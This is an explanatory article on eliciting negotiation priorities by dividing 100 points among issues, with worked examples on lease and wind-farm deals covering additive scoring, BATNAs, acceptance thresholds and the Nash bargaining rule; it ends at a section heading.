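# Allocating a fixed budget of points to elicit priorities before a negotiation

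## What the method is for and where it came from

A party uses point allocation to record, before a negotiation, how much it values each issue. The party divides a fixed total, usually 100 points, among the issues, such as price and delivery date. It then scores the possible outcomes on each issue, and the sum of those scores gives the value of any complete deal. Negotiators use these values to compare offers, and mediators and computer programs use them to look for deals that both sides would prefer. The method belongs to negotiation analysis, a branch of decision theory, but asking people to split 100 points is an older technique from experimental psychology.

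### Why priorities are worth knowing

Suppose a landlord and a prospective tenant have agreed on the rent but not on when the lease starts or how long it runs. The tenant must leave his present flat on 31 May and badly wants to start on 1 June. He slightly prefers a one-year lease to a two-year one. The landlord would like a July start so that she can repaint without hurrying, but she cares far more about getting a two-year lease, because finding tenants takes time and loses her rent. If they compromise halfway on both, the lease starts in mid-June and runs for eighteen months. The tenant pays for two weeks in a hotel, and the landlord has to advertise the flat again six months sooner than she hoped. They would both do better if he accepted a two-year lease in exchange for a 1 June start.

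In negotiation analysis, the start date and the length of the lease are *issues*. Each possible settlement of an issue, such as 1 June, is an *option*, and a complete agreement with one option for every issue is a *package*. Suppose the tenant gives 80 of his 100 points to the date and 20 to the length, while the landlord gives 25 to the date and 75 to the length. These points are their *issue weights*. Each party's *score sheet* consists of the issue weights and the scores for the options. If a halfway option is worth half the points of the best one, meeting in the middle on both issues gives each of them 50. If they swap, so that he gets his preferred date and she gets her preferred length, he scores 80 and she scores 75. His points and hers can't usefully be compared, so each should compare the swap only with his or her own 50. The swap is an *efficient* package, meaning that no change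 to it could help one of them without hurting the other.

Real negotiators often miss such swaps. Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, report that several studies of two-party negotiations found inefficient compromises "more often than not". Negotiators can improve on these compromises by trading issues, but Vo and Padgham (2007), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations*, also mention finding attributes on which the parties do not really conflict, and searching within an attribute for values that give one party more at little loss to the other. Comparing the parties' score sheets would quickly expose a false conflict, because both would have given their top score to the same option. The sheets help less in the search for new values, because an option nobody has listed has no score.

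But somebody has to know the priorities to propose the swap. The landlord can easily find out that her tenant prefers June and a one-year lease, but if she assumes he cares equally about both, she has little reason to suggest it. He may not tell her the truth, because he can get more in return for a concession he doesn't mind making if she thinks he minds it a lot. People are also often vague about their own priorities until they have to choose. A fixed total makes them choose, because every point they give to the date leaves one fewer for the length.

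A party's *BATNA*, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it will do if the talks fail. The tenant's might be to rent a more expensive flat across town, and he should refuse any package that is worse for him than that flat, however it compares with other packages. Parties often negotiate through an *agent*, a person or system that negotiates for the *principal*, the party whose interests are at issue. For example, a letting agent may negotiate for the landlord, who is then the principal.

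### From loud tones to bargaining tables

Psychologists were the first to use point allocation, as far as Collewet and Koster (2023) could establish in *Preference estimation from point allocation experiments*, which cites Metfessel in 1947, Comrey in 1950 and Guilford in 1954. People used it to rate the intensity of stimuli. Warren Torgerson, whose 1958 textbook gave the method much of its theory, describes the task in his encyclopedia article *Scaling* as the "constant sum" method, in which a subject divides 100 points between two stimuli to match the ratio he or she perceives. If one tone seems three times as loud as another, it gets 75 points and the other gets 25.

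Torgerson adds that, of the methods that rely on judgments of ratio, only this one has a built-in check on whether people can make such judgments at all. Suppose someone hears tone A as three times as loud as tone B, and B as twice as loud as tone C. They should then hear A as six times as loud as C and split the points between those two at about 86 to 14. If they split them 60 to 40, something is wrong with the judgments or with the assumption behind them. A negotiator who divides 100 points once among all the issues has no such check, because there is no second answer to compare with the first.

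Comrey favoured pairs because he thought they made the task easier. According to Collewet and Koster, later studies that compared pairs with larger sets of items found no systematic differences in the answers. They also describe the technique's use in other fields. Marketing researchers had shoppers distribute chips among brands, and health economists asked people to distribute donor livers among groups of patients, or a budget among health programmes. Most of these respondents divided points among whole alternatives, such as brands, whereas a negotiator divides them among the aspects of a single deal. The negotiator's task is closer to a strand of consumer research, mentioned by Collewet and Koster only in a footnote, in which people divide points among a product's attributes to show which ones matter to them.

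The idea of valuing a whole deal by adding up the values of its parts came from decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically. Wachowicz (2010), in *Decision Support in Software Supported Negotiations*, traces it to Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives and to Raiffa's 1982 book on negotiation. Consultants also had the idea early. Lax and Sebenius, in *Interests*, cite Barclay and Peterson's 1976 technical report, "Multi-attribute Utility Models for Negotiators", published by the firm Decisions and Designs.

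The same firm subcontracted a review that brings the two traditions together, *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978). It compares ways of finding out how much weight a person puts on each aspect of a choice. An analyst can ask for the weights directly, or can have the person judge whole alternatives and work the weights out statistically. Asking directly usually takes far fewer judgments, which helps when there is little time to prepare for a negotiation. Most of the direct techniques came from psychological scaling, and John and Edwards warned that the transfer was not straightforward, because subjects in scaling experiments judge concrete stimuli, whereas the importance of an issue is an abstraction that exists "only in the decision-maker's head".

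John and Edwards also addressed the objection that weights hardly matter. Statisticians had shown that when the attributes of the alternatives are uncorrelated or positively correlated, almost any set of weights gives nearly the same results. In one of John and Edwards's examples, four uncorrelated attributes have true weights of 40, 22, 20 and 18 per cent, and scores calculated with equal weights correlate with the correct scores at 0.944. On that evidence, a negotiator could skip allocating points and weight every issue equally.

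They replied that nobody seriously considers all the alternatives. Once people discard the options that are worse all round, each remaining option is better on one attribute only by being worse on another. The correlations between attributes then turn negative, and the argument for equal weights no longer holds. This clearly applies to negotiation, because the other side will rarely concede everything at once. If the tenant had given 50 points each to the date and the length, the swap would have scored 50 on his sheet, the same as meeting in the middle, and he could not have seen from his scores that the swap was the better deal.

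Software then made the method easy to use. Inspire, a web-based system that Gregory Kersten developed in the 1990s, takes users through the scoring and then displays the value of each offer during the talks. Wachowicz lists it with Negoisst and several similar systems used for teaching, training and research. Smartsettle, also from the 1990s, was meant for actual disputes. The total is set at 100 for convenience, so that users can read a package's score as a percentage of satisfaction. By 2010 additive scoring of this kind was common enough for Wachowicz to call it "classical" while proposing two replacements for it.

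### Four uses of a score sheet

People use score sheets for four purposes, and an objection that is serious for one can be irrelevant to another.

In **private preparation**, a party fills in a sheet for its own use. The sheet lets it rank the packages in advance, plan which concessions to make first, and check during the talks whether a new offer is better than the last. The party has no reason to lie strategically, since nobody else sees the sheet. The danger is that the sheet misstates what the party wants, because the party will then turn down good offers and accept bad ones with more confidence than it would have had without numbers.

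When a principal uses points for **instructing an agent**, the priorities must be passed on accurately. If the principal supplies exact numbers, the agent only needs to copy them correctly. Many principals instead supply a description or a picture, which the agent has to turn into numbers. If the agent misinterprets it, they may negotiate skilfully for something the principal did not quite want. This error is separate from any mistake in the principal's own judgments.

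A **confidential report to a mediator or a program** is the most ambitious of these uses. Both parties submit sheets to a neutral third party, neither sees the other's, and the third party looks for packages that score well on both. Wachowicz describes a stage after the negotiation in which a facilitator or mediator checks the agreement for gains the parties missed. Some procedures go further and let the points settle the outcome. Adjusted Winner, for example, divides disputed items between two people according to the points each has put on them. Because the sheet influences what a party gets, the party has a reason to distort it. The tenant might exaggerate how much the length of the lease matters to him, hoping to get something in return for giving way on it.

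Finally, with **assigned scores**, the designer of a classroom exercise or experiment writes the score sheets instead of eliciting them, and the participants bargain as if the numbers were their own preferences. This suits research well because the experimenter knows what every package is worth to each side and can calculate exactly how much value a pair of negotiators missed. However, because the scores are accurate by definition, such a study can show how people bargain once they have a score sheet, but not whether they could have produced an accurate one themselves.

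Most published experience with the method concerns assigned scores or students using teaching software. This experience leaves out the step on which the other three uses depend, so general claims that the method works need caution.

### Use in real negotiations

The best-documented early case is an international conference on oil tanker safety and pollution, for which the United States delegation had little time to prepare. *Negotiation of International Oil Tanker Standards* (Ulvila and Snider, 1980) describes how analysts and negotiators together built and refined a multiattribute value model, the same type of model as the score sheet. It included the views of many of the negotiating countries as well as those of the United States. The American negotiators found the model useful for evaluating proposals and anticipating other delegations' positions, and they also used it to explain themselves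 to interest groups at home. It helped them identify a compromise very similar to the one the conference adopted.

This is encouraging, but it is one case reported by people close to the work. Snider was at the US Coast Guard, and Ulvila worked for a decision-analysis consultancy. Nobody knows what the delegation would have proposed without the model. Even without it, experienced diplomats might have seen a compromise that many countries were ready to accept. The strongest evidence is probably the negotiators' own view that the model helped them prepare, and that view concerns only private preparation.

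Later surveys add only limited evidence about point allocation. Spector (1993), introducing a collection of papers on international negotiation, noted that researchers had typically used quantitative methods to explain past negotiations rather than to support live ones. Seventeen years later, Wachowicz could still find "only a few examples" of formal models in large real negotiations. Two well-known ones are the Deep Ocean Mining Model, which helped developed and developing countries agree on sharing the profits of seabed mining during the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, and RAINS, which European governments used in negotiating limits on air pollution. Both models forecast the consequences of an agreement, such as what a mine would earn or where the pollution would fall, and neither involved asking the parties to divide points among their priorities.

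His remaining examples are closer to the method. Family_Winner, from Victoria University in Australia, was meant for divorcing couples, and a team was adapting Smartsettle for negotiations between First Nations and the government of Alberta. But Wachowicz describes both as still under development, so in 2010 they showed that people were interested in the method, but not yet what results it produced.

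Negotiators probably use points more often than the published record shows. A company that scores its priorities before a contract negotiation has no reason to publish its scores, and good reasons to keep them from the people it will be bargaining with next year. Because there are so few published cases, there is very little evidence from real negotiations on whether parties who use points reach better agreements than they would have without them.

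## From a fixed total of points to a score for every package

*Negotiation and the Web* (Kersten and Noronha, 1998) explains that Inspire has a separate screen for each step of filling in a score sheet. On the first, the user divides 100 points among the issues. The second lists the options for each issue and shows the points the user gave that issue. The best option gets all of those points, the worst gets zero, and the user scores the others in between.

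The process took about fifteen minutes, including a further step in which users rated some complete packages. On a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 7 (extremely difficult), the 198 users who answered gave an average of 2.8 for weighting the issues and 3.1 for rating the options. Users evidently found it easy to produce numbers, but those numbers may still have been inaccurate.

Suppose a developer wants to build a wind farm beside a village and is negotiating with a residents' group. The farm could have 12, 9 or 6 turbines. The developer's yearly payment to a village fund could be low, medium or high, and the construction crews could work long, medium or short hours. The two parties fill in their sheets like this:

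| Issue | Option | Developer | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| | 9 | 40 | 15 |
| | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Payment | Low | 25 | 0 |
| | Medium | 15 | 30 |
| | High | 0 | 50 |
| Working hours | Long | 15 | 0 |
| | Medium | 10 | 15 |
| | Short | 0 | 30 |

The issue weights are therefore 60, 25 and 15 for the developer and 20, 50 and 30 for the residents.

The scores within an issue don't have to be evenly spaced. Going from 6 turbines to 9 is worth 40 points to the developer, but going from 9 to 12 is worth only 20, perhaps because revenue from the first nine already covers the access road and the grid connection. The best option also doesn't have to be at one end of the range. *The MARS Approach in the Verbal and Holistic Evaluation* (Górecka, Roszkowska and Wachowicz, 2016) describes an Inspire exercise about a musician's contract in which the number of new songs a year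 ranges from 11 to 15. One party's ideal contract, which scores the full 100, has 14.

### Adding up the scores

Written as a formula, a package's score is:

V(package) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Here n is the number of issues, xₖ is the option the package contains on issue k, and vₖ(xₖ) is the score of that option. The issue weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 100, and the scores on issue k run from 0 to wₖ, so a party's worst possible package scores 0 and its best scores 100. Adding up the option scores in this way is called the *additive model*. An equivalent version scores the options on every issue from 0 to 1 and multiplies each score by the issue's weight. The developer's score for 9 turbines would then be two-thirds, which multiplied by the issue's weight of 60 again gives 40.

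The additive model saves a great deal of work. Each party to the wind-farm talks scores nine options and gets a score for each of the 27 packages. In the musician's exercise, 16 option scores are enough to score 240 packages, which few people would have the patience to rate one by one.

An obvious compromise on the wind farm is to take the middle option on every issue. This gives the developer 40 + 15 + 10 = 65 points and the residents 15 + 30 + 15 = 60. Both sides can do better. If the farm has 12 turbines instead of 9, the developer gains 20 points and the residents lose 15. If the payment also rises from medium to high, the residents gain 20 and the developer loses 15. Each side ends up with 5 more points than under the compromise, 70 for the developer and 65 for the residents.

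Nine of the 27 packages are efficient:

| Turbines | Payment | Hours | Developer | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Low | Long | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | Low | Medium | 95 | 15 |
| 12 | Medium | Long | 90 | 30 |
| 12 | Medium | Medium | 85 | 45 |
| 12 | Medium | Short | 75 | 60 |
| 12 | High | Medium | 70 | 65 |
| 12 | High | Short | 60 | 80 |
| 9 | High | Short | 40 | 95 |
| 6 | High | Short | 0 | 100 |

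Seven of the nine packages have 12 turbines, although the residents would prefer fewer. They care much more about the payment and the hours, so it makes sense for them to accept more turbines and ask for a lot in return.

The two scores also give a rough idea of how much the parties' interests conflict. Kersten, Madan Mohan and colleagues (1998), in *Learning Business Negotiations with Web-based Systems*, note that if two parties' preferences are exactly opposed, their scores for any package add up to 100, whereas if their preferences are identical, both can score 100, for a total of 200. The highest total on the wind farm is 140, for 12 turbines, a high payment and short hours, so the parties have plenty to argue about but can also gain quite a lot from a good trade.

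Negotiators with score sheets don't always find these gains. Kersten, Madan Mohan and their co-authors used Inspire in courses at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, where 22 participants reached agreements. Only about 34 per cent of them reached efficient ones, although the researchers counted just 180 possible packages. The group was small, but the result isn't surprising, because each participant could see only their own scores.

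A score sheet also shows how many points a party would lose by making each concession. In the musician's exercise, Górecka and colleagues describe a party that opens with its ideal contract, worth 100 points to it, and receives a counter-offer worth 51. The party can then calculate that it would lose 14 points by giving up one concert and asking for one more song, and 15 by giving up two concerts. The wind-farm developer can see from its own sheet that it loses only 5 points by moving from long to medium hours, so this is a small concession it can offer early, but the sheet doesn't show that the move is worth 15 points to the residents.

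Because each party scores concessions on its own sheet, one side can make a concession that the other doesn't recognise. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System*, describe two Inspire users with the pseudonyms "misty" and "ldias". The fourth offer from ldias gave him fewer points than his third, but it gave misty fewer points too. She thought he was hardening his position and quickly accepted before his offers got any worse. Inspire then suggested several better packages, and after another offer each they settled on an efficient one.

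The same thing could easily happen over the wind farm. Suppose the developer has offered 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours, and now proposes the middle option on every issue instead. It gives up three turbines and takes back part of the payment, which lowers its own score by 5 points overall. It may expect some gratitude, but the residents' score also falls by 5.

### Options between the listed ones

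The parties could also agree on 10 turbines, which isn't on the list. For a numerical issue like this one, Inspire can estimate the missing score by drawing a straight line between the two nearest listed options. If x lies between the listed options a and b, its score is

v(x) = v(a) + (x − a) / (b − a) × [v(b) − v(a)]

Ten turbines is a third of the way from 9 to 12, so the developer's score is 40 + ⅓ × 20, or about 46.7. The residents' score falls from 15 to 10. The program draws a separate line between each pair of neighbouring options, which keeps the bend in the developer's scores at 9 turbines. A single line from 6 to 12 would have given 9 turbines a score of 30 instead of 40.

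Interpolation works well when value changes gradually between the listed options, but it misses sudden jumps. Suppose a farm with more than 10 turbines needs an expensive second substation. The developer may then prefer 10 turbines to 11, but the straight line gives 11 turbines the higher score, 53.3. In that case, the developer should list 10 and 11 as separate options and score them directly.

Scores can't be interpolated for an issue with no numerical scale. If someone suggests long hours in summer and short hours in winter, each party has to score the new option itself. Kersten and Noronha planned to allow this in Inspire's successor, INSS.

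### When the scores don't add up

Adding scores makes sense only if the value of an option doesn't depend on what the parties agree about the other issues. Decision analysts express this through *preferential independence*. A group of issues is preferentially independent of the others if a party ranks the possible settlements of that group in the same order whatever it agrees on the other issues.

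Suppose the developer will lose a subsidy unless the wind farm is running by the end of the year. Crews working long or medium hours can finish 12 turbines in time, but crews working short hours can finish only 9. The developer then prefers 12 turbines to 9 if the hours are long, and 9 to 12 if the hours are short. No set of scores, added together, can reproduce these preferences. The hours add the same amount to both packages in each comparison, so the score for 12 turbines would have to be both higher and lower than the score for 9.

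A developer that used its original sheet anyway would get bad advice. The sheet gives 60 points to a package of 12 turbines, a high payment and short hours, and only 40 to the same package with 9 turbines. A program looking for good deals might well recommend the first, although the developer prefers the second.

The sum can fail even when a party always ranks the options on each issue in the same order. Suppose the payment to the village is a rate per turbine, and the residents had 12 turbines in mind when they gave the high rate 50 points. With 6 turbines, the same rate brings in half as much money, so it may be worth only 25 points to them. They still want a higher rate and shorter hours, however many turbines are built. But if they had to choose between a high rate with long hours and a low rate with short hours, they would choose the high rate with 12 turbines (50 points against 30)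 and the short hours with 6 (30 against 25). A sum can't represent this because it assumes that the trade-off between payment and hours doesn't depend on the number of turbines.

Preferential independence therefore has to hold for groups of issues as well as for single ones. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if it does, and there are at least three issues, all of which matter and can vary continuously, then the options on each issue can be scored so that the total scores rank packages in the party's order. With only two issues, or with short lists of options like those in the wind-farm talks, the ranking has to meet further conditions.

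The parties can often solve the problem by defining the issues differently. If they negotiate the total yearly payment instead of a rate per turbine, the money no longer depends on the number of turbines. The developer can deal with its subsidy deadline by combining turbines and hours into one issue with nine options, such as "12 turbines, short hours". It then scores nine combinations instead of six separate options, which is manageable here but would soon become tedious with more issues or longer lists of options.

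Inspire didn't test for any of this. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Negotiation Via the World Wide Web*, write that "any possible interactions are assumed to be insignificant". The program also chose a small set of complete packages for users to rate, but this step kept the same assumption, because it used linear regression, a standard statistical technique, to find the option scores whose sums came closest to the ratings. It did let users correct scores that had seemed sensible one issue at a time but produced odd results in combination.

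However, the regression also assumed that a package's score was the sum of the scores of its parts. If the developer gave a low rating to a package with 12 turbines and short hours, the program had no way to record that the combination was the problem. It could only lower the score of 12 turbines or of short hours in every package, or treat the difference as error. Kersten and Noronha's 1998 paper adds that the program didn't display the recalculated scores, so users couldn't easily have noticed.

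The additive model also assumes that a good result on one issue can make up for a bad result on another. This is often an advantage, since a negotiator who rejected every offer with one disappointing term would miss many good deals. But Wachowicz (2010), in *Metody i narzędzia wspomagania fazy prenegocjacyjnej*, a Polish article on preparing for negotiations, cites experiments in which a substantial share of negotiators rejected the idea of compensation. One of the alternatives he proposes doesn't allow such compensation.

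The residents' sheet, for example, gives 80 points to 12 turbines with a high payment and short hours. If some residents would refuse 12 turbines at any price, that score is badly misleading. To rank every package with 9 turbines above every package with 12, the residents would have to give 9 turbines more points than the payment and the hours combined, which takes more than half of the 100 points. Removing 12 turbines from the list would be simpler.

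### What the fixed total leaves out

Suppose the developer works out what it would gain in money by getting its best option instead of its worst on each issue. The answer is £6 million for the turbines, £2.5 million for the payment and £1.5 million for the hours. It divides each amount by the total of £10 million, multiplies by 100 and gets 60, 25 and 15. A much smaller developer, with £600,000, £250,000 and £150,000 at stake, would get exactly the same weights. In general, if rₖ is what a party stands to gain on issue k, the weight is

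wₖ = 100 × rₖ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

and multiplying all the gains by the same number changes nothing. The points record how a party's stakes are divided among the issues, but not how large they are.

A party's worst package scores 0 whether it would be mildly disappointing or ruinous, so the party needs a separate threshold to decide when to walk away.

A party doesn't need to know how large its stakes are if it uses its sheet only to compare packages for itself. But comparing one party's scores with the other's can mislead. With the middle option on every issue, the developer has 65 points and the residents have 60, but that doesn't mean the developer has done better. The residents may have more at stake, because they may have to live beside the turbines for 25 years, while the developer may have a dozen other sites.

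The designers of Inspire considered it meaningless to compare one party's points with the other's, and built the program so that it never does. When a user looks at a graph of the negotiation, the program scores both sides' offers on that user's own sheet. It uses both sheets to check whether an agreement is efficient, but the result doesn't depend on how the two parties' points compare. It would be the same if the residents multiplied all their scores by ten.

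The participants in Bangalore scored 82 on average for their agreements, whereas American, Canadian and Finnish users scored between 40 and 60. Kersten and colleagues suggested that the high scores might reflect the competitiveness of Indian negotiators. But each score is relative to what that person called the best possible package, so a high average could equally come from pairs whose preferences conflicted less. Users could also change their points during the talks, and Kersten and Noronha had noticed some doing so repeatedly, apparently to finish with a higher score.

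A mediator who wants to choose among the efficient packages may have to compare the parties' scores. The simplest rule is to pick the package with the highest total, which is 12 turbines, a high payment and short hours, at 60 + 80 = 140. This treats a point on the developer's sheet as worth the same as a point on the residents'. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) propose that a common unit, a change in the outcome that counts as equally valuable to everyone, could justify such an assumption. They show that when people choose among lotteries with money prizes, giving everyone's scores the same range and adding them amounts to using a small shift in probability from the lowest prize to the highest as the common unit.

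That unit makes sense when everyone agrees which prize is best and which is worst. But the developer's best package, with 12 turbines, a low payment and long hours, is the residents' worst. To set a unit, the mediator would have to find some other change that both parties want, and the choice of change can decide the outcome.

Suppose she declares that moving from the middle option on every issue to 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours is equally valuable to both sides. This change adds 5 points to each score, so a point is worth the same on both sheets, and the package with 140 points has the highest total. But she could just as well start from 9 turbines, a low payment and short hours, and move to the same final package. Both parties want this change too, but it adds 5 points for the developer and 20 for the residents. If it is equally valuable to both, each of the developer's points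 is worth four of the residents'. The package with the highest total is then 12 turbines, a low payment and long hours, which is the developer's first choice on every issue. Caradonna and Raines accept that several units can be valid for the same preferences and that choosing among them requires further economic or ethical arguments.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual reasons for still giving everyone the same total. A fixed total gives each person an equal say, much as each voter has one vote. Without it, a rule that adds up scores would give every item to someone who put an enormous value on all of them. One might also care what share of their own best possible result people get, rather than how much they gain in absolute terms. On that view it makes sense to compare the developer's 65 with the residents' 60. But this is a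 judgment about fairness, and a villager with far more to lose than the company might reasonably reject it.

Aziz also offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on comparing the parties. If a package's total is a certain fraction of the highest possible total, no other package can multiply everyone's score by more than the inverse of that fraction. The middle option on every issue has a total of 125 out of a possible 140, so no other package can raise both parties' scores by more than 12 per cent. This limit still holds if either party multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, because the percentage gains don't change. They do change if a party moves its zero, for instance by counting only the points it gains over having no agreement.

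## Minimum acceptance thresholds

To decide when to walk away, the wind-farm developer has to score its BATNA, or what it will do if the talks fail. That score is its *acceptance threshold*, the lowest package score it will accept. Economists usually call this a reservation value, or a reservation price if only money is at stake.

### Scoring the alternative

The usual recipe appears in the Program on Negotiation's *BATNA Basics* (2012), a guide from Harvard Law School. Negotiators list what they could do without a deal, estimate what each course is worth, pick the best, and work out which deal would be only just as good. The guide's example is Jim Shapiro, who owned 49 per cent of a construction company and whose partner offered him $8.5 million for his shares. Going to court would cost Shapiro $500,000. He had about a 70 per cent chance of getting $10 million there, and would probably get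 $3 million if he lost. On average, court was therefore worth

0.7 × $10m + 0.3 × $3m − $0.5m = $7.4m

Shapiro turned the offer down because he considered $10 million his fair share. He regretted it once the trial was under way.

With several issues there is an extra step, because the party has to put its alternative on the same scale as the packages. Suppose the developer's BATNA is to apply for permission to build at another site. It expects 9 turbines there, a low payment and long working hours, which score 40 + 25 + 15 = 80 on its sheet. But that site is further from the grid, and the longer cable would cost £1 million. The sheet has no issue for cables. Since the developer's 100 points stand for £10 million, it can deduct 10 points, which leaves 70. It also has only a 75 per cent chance of getting permission. If the application fails, it will have no wind farm at all, which it considers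 about as good as building 6 turbines here with a high payment and medium hours, a package worth 10 points. Its threshold is

0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55

The residents' BATNA is to fight the wind farm at a public inquiry. If they win, there will be no turbines, which they would like as much as their best package, so they score that outcome at 100. If they lose, they expect 12 turbines, a low payment and long hours, which score 0. They put their chance of winning at 55 per cent, so the inquiry has an expected score of 55. They would also have to pay a lawyer, and to avoid the bill they would accept at most 9 turbines instead of 6. That difference is worth 5 points on their sheet, so their threshold is 50.

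The residents' threshold depends heavily on how likely they think they are to win the inquiry. If their real chance is 40 per cent, the threshold should be 35, and if it is 75 per cent, the threshold should be 70. The averaging also assumes that they don't mind risk. A score sheet records which of two certain outcomes a party prefers, not necessarily how it feels about gambles. Residents who dread losing the inquiry should accept somewhat less than 50 to avoid that risk.

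The cable is an easy omission to correct because it has a price, but other omissions are harder to notice. *BATNA Basics* describes a homeowner, Larry, who nearly switched to an insurer charging 30 per cent less than his own. When he compared the small print, he found that the two policies covered different things and that his existing insurer offered the better deal. A party that scores its BATNA only on the issues under negotiation can easily miss such differences.

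An agent may also have a different BATNA from the principal. In one example from the guide, an equipment manufacturer sent Frank, a new recruit, to negotiate a major contract with a resort. The company's alternative was to find another big contract. When pressed about his own, Frank said it was probably to look for another job. An agent in that position might be tempted to accept a package below the principal's threshold, so the principal should set that threshold.

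### One minimum or several

The threshold applies to the total score, so a party can accept a bad result on one issue if it gets enough on the others. The developer would accept 12 turbines with a high payment and short hours, which scores 60, even though this package includes its worst option on two of the three issues.

A minimum on each issue rules out such trades. Suppose both parties make the moderate-sounding demand of at least their middle option on every issue. The developer then refuses 6 turbines, a high payment or short hours, and the residents refuse 12 turbines, a low payment or long hours. This leaves only the package with the middle option on every issue, out of 27 possible packages. Both parties would score 5 points more with 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours.

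A minimum on a single issue makes sense when no gain on other issues could compensate for falling below it, as for residents who would refuse 12 turbines whatever they were offered in return. It causes trouble when a party sets it only because it would like to do well on that issue.

Ordinary advice can blur the distinction between a minimum for each issue and a minimum for the whole package. The Program on Negotiation's *reservation price*, a short online explanation, suggests that with several issues the limit might be a package, such as the lowest salary, benefits and responsibilities someone would accept in a job. Someone who treats these as three separate minimums will reject a job that pays slightly less than their minimum salary but has superb benefits. A threshold score avoids this because very different packages can have the same score. For example, the developer scores exactly 55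 with 9 turbines, a medium payment and short hours, and also with 9 turbines, a high payment and long hours.

An *aspiration level* is the score a party hopes to reach, which is different from either kind of minimum. Ambitious aspirations seem to help. According to an article on their review, Deborah Zetik and Alice Stuhlmacher found that negotiators with specific, challenging goals consistently do better than those with low or vague ones. But a party should use its aspiration to guide what it asks for and its threshold to decide what it accepts. Shapiro used his aspiration of $10 million as a threshold. If the developer and the residents did the same with aspirations of 75 and 65, no package would be acceptable to both.

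### Choosing among the packages that pass

With thresholds of 55 and 50, 20 of the 27 wind-farm packages drop out because at least one party would do better without a deal. Seven remain:

| Turbines | Payment | Hours | Developer | Residents | Gains over thresholds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Medium | Short | 75 | 60 | 20 and 10 | 200 |
| 12 | High | Long | 75 | 50 | 20 and 0 | 0 |
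| 12 | High | Medium | 70 | 65 | 15 and 15 | 225 |
| 12 | High | Short | 60 | 80 | 5 and 30 | 150 |
| 9 | Medium | Medium | 65 | 60 | 10 and 10 | 100 |
| 9 | Medium | Short | 55 | 75 | 0 and 25 | 0 |
| 9 | High | Long | 55 | 65 | 0 and 15 | 0 |

The last column shows how to find the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. If V is a party's score for a package and t is its threshold, the rule picks the package that passes both thresholds and has the highest value of

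(V₁ − t₁) × (V₂ − t₂)

Here that is 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours, which gives the developer 70 and the residents 65.

This rule avoids comparing one party's points with the other's. If the residents multiplied all their scores and their threshold by ten, every product would be ten times as large and the same package would win. The equal gains of 15 are a coincidence, and after the multiplication they would be 15 and 150. Nash proved that only his rule has this property and also always picks an efficient agreement, treats the parties alike when their positions are identical, and doesn't change its choice when someone removes an agreement it hadn't chosen. His proof assumes a continuous range of agreements, so it doesn't directly apply to a list of 27. The product is still a reasonable rule of thumb for mediators working with a short list.

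The thresholds affect the choice even among packages that easily pass them. If both were 0, the rule would pick 12 turbines, a high payment and short hours, because 60 × 80 is more than 70 × 65. The developer would then get 10 fewer points and the residents 15 more.

Researchers sometimes have to leave out acceptance thresholds. *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems* (Wachowicz and Roszkowska, 2018) applied the Nash rule to the Inspire exercise about a musician's contract. The exercise gave neither side a BATNA, so Wachowicz and Roszkowska set both thresholds at 0. The rule picked a contract with 7 concerts, 14 songs, 2.5 per cent royalties and a $200,000 signing bonus, worth 76 points to the entertainment company and 84 to the musician. If the company had had an alternative worth 60 points, the product of each side's points above its threshold would be 16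 × 84 = 1,344 for that contract. A contract with 2 per cent royalties and a $150,000 bonus, worth 86 points to the company and 68 to the musician, would have a higher product, 26 × 68 = 1,768.

Howard Raiffa's rule, which Wachowicz and Roszkowska also describe, uses the thresholds too. It gives each party the same share of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its threshold. The developer could gain at most 20 points and the residents at most 30, and each can have 62.5 per cent of its maximum. This gives the developer a score of 67.5 and the residents 68.75. These scores fall between those of two packages that differ only in working hours, so the parties could reach them by setting the hours a quarter of the way from medium to short.

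### Overstated thresholds

A mediator who uses either rule has to ask the parties for their thresholds, and each party can gain by overstating its own. If the residents claim 65 instead of 50, only four packages pass, and the Nash rule picks 12 turbines, a high payment and short hours. The residents then get 80 instead of 65, and the developer gets 60 instead of 70. Any claim above 57.5 and below 80 has the same effect. Under Raiffa's rule, a claim of 65 would raise the residents' score from 68.75 to 74.

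The developer can do the same. This table shows the scores under the Nash rule, with the developer's first:

| | Residents claim 50 | Residents claim 65 | Residents claim 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer claims 55** | 70 and 65 | 60 and 80 | 60 and 80 |
| **Developer claims 65** | 75 and 60 | 70 and 65 | No package |

If both parties exaggerate and claim 65, they get the same package as if both had been honest. A party that stays honest while the other exaggerates does worse. But if the developer claims 65 and the residents claim 70, no package passes. The developer then applies for its other site and the residents go to the inquiry, although any of seven packages would have been at least as good for both.

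In the table, each party could pick the ideal lie if it knew the other's scores and threshold. Parties usually don't know these, so they have to weigh a better deal against a higher risk of no deal. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed this choice for a single issue, the price of an object. A buyer and a seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at a price between the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

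Suppose they split the difference, and each knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. In one equilibrium, where neither can expect to do better by changing strategy alone, they offer

seller's offer = ⅔ × true minimum + £25

buyer's offer = ⅔ × true maximum + £8.33

A seller who would accept £30 therefore asks for £45, and a buyer who would pay £50 offers only £41.67. They don't trade, although any price between £30 and £50 would have suited them both. With these strategies, the pair trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least £25. That happens in 28 per cent of cases, whereas honest offers would produce a trade in 50 per cent. The lost trades are those that would have benefited the parties least, so the parties still capture 84 per cent of the possible gains on average.

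### Why a cleverer procedure can't fix this

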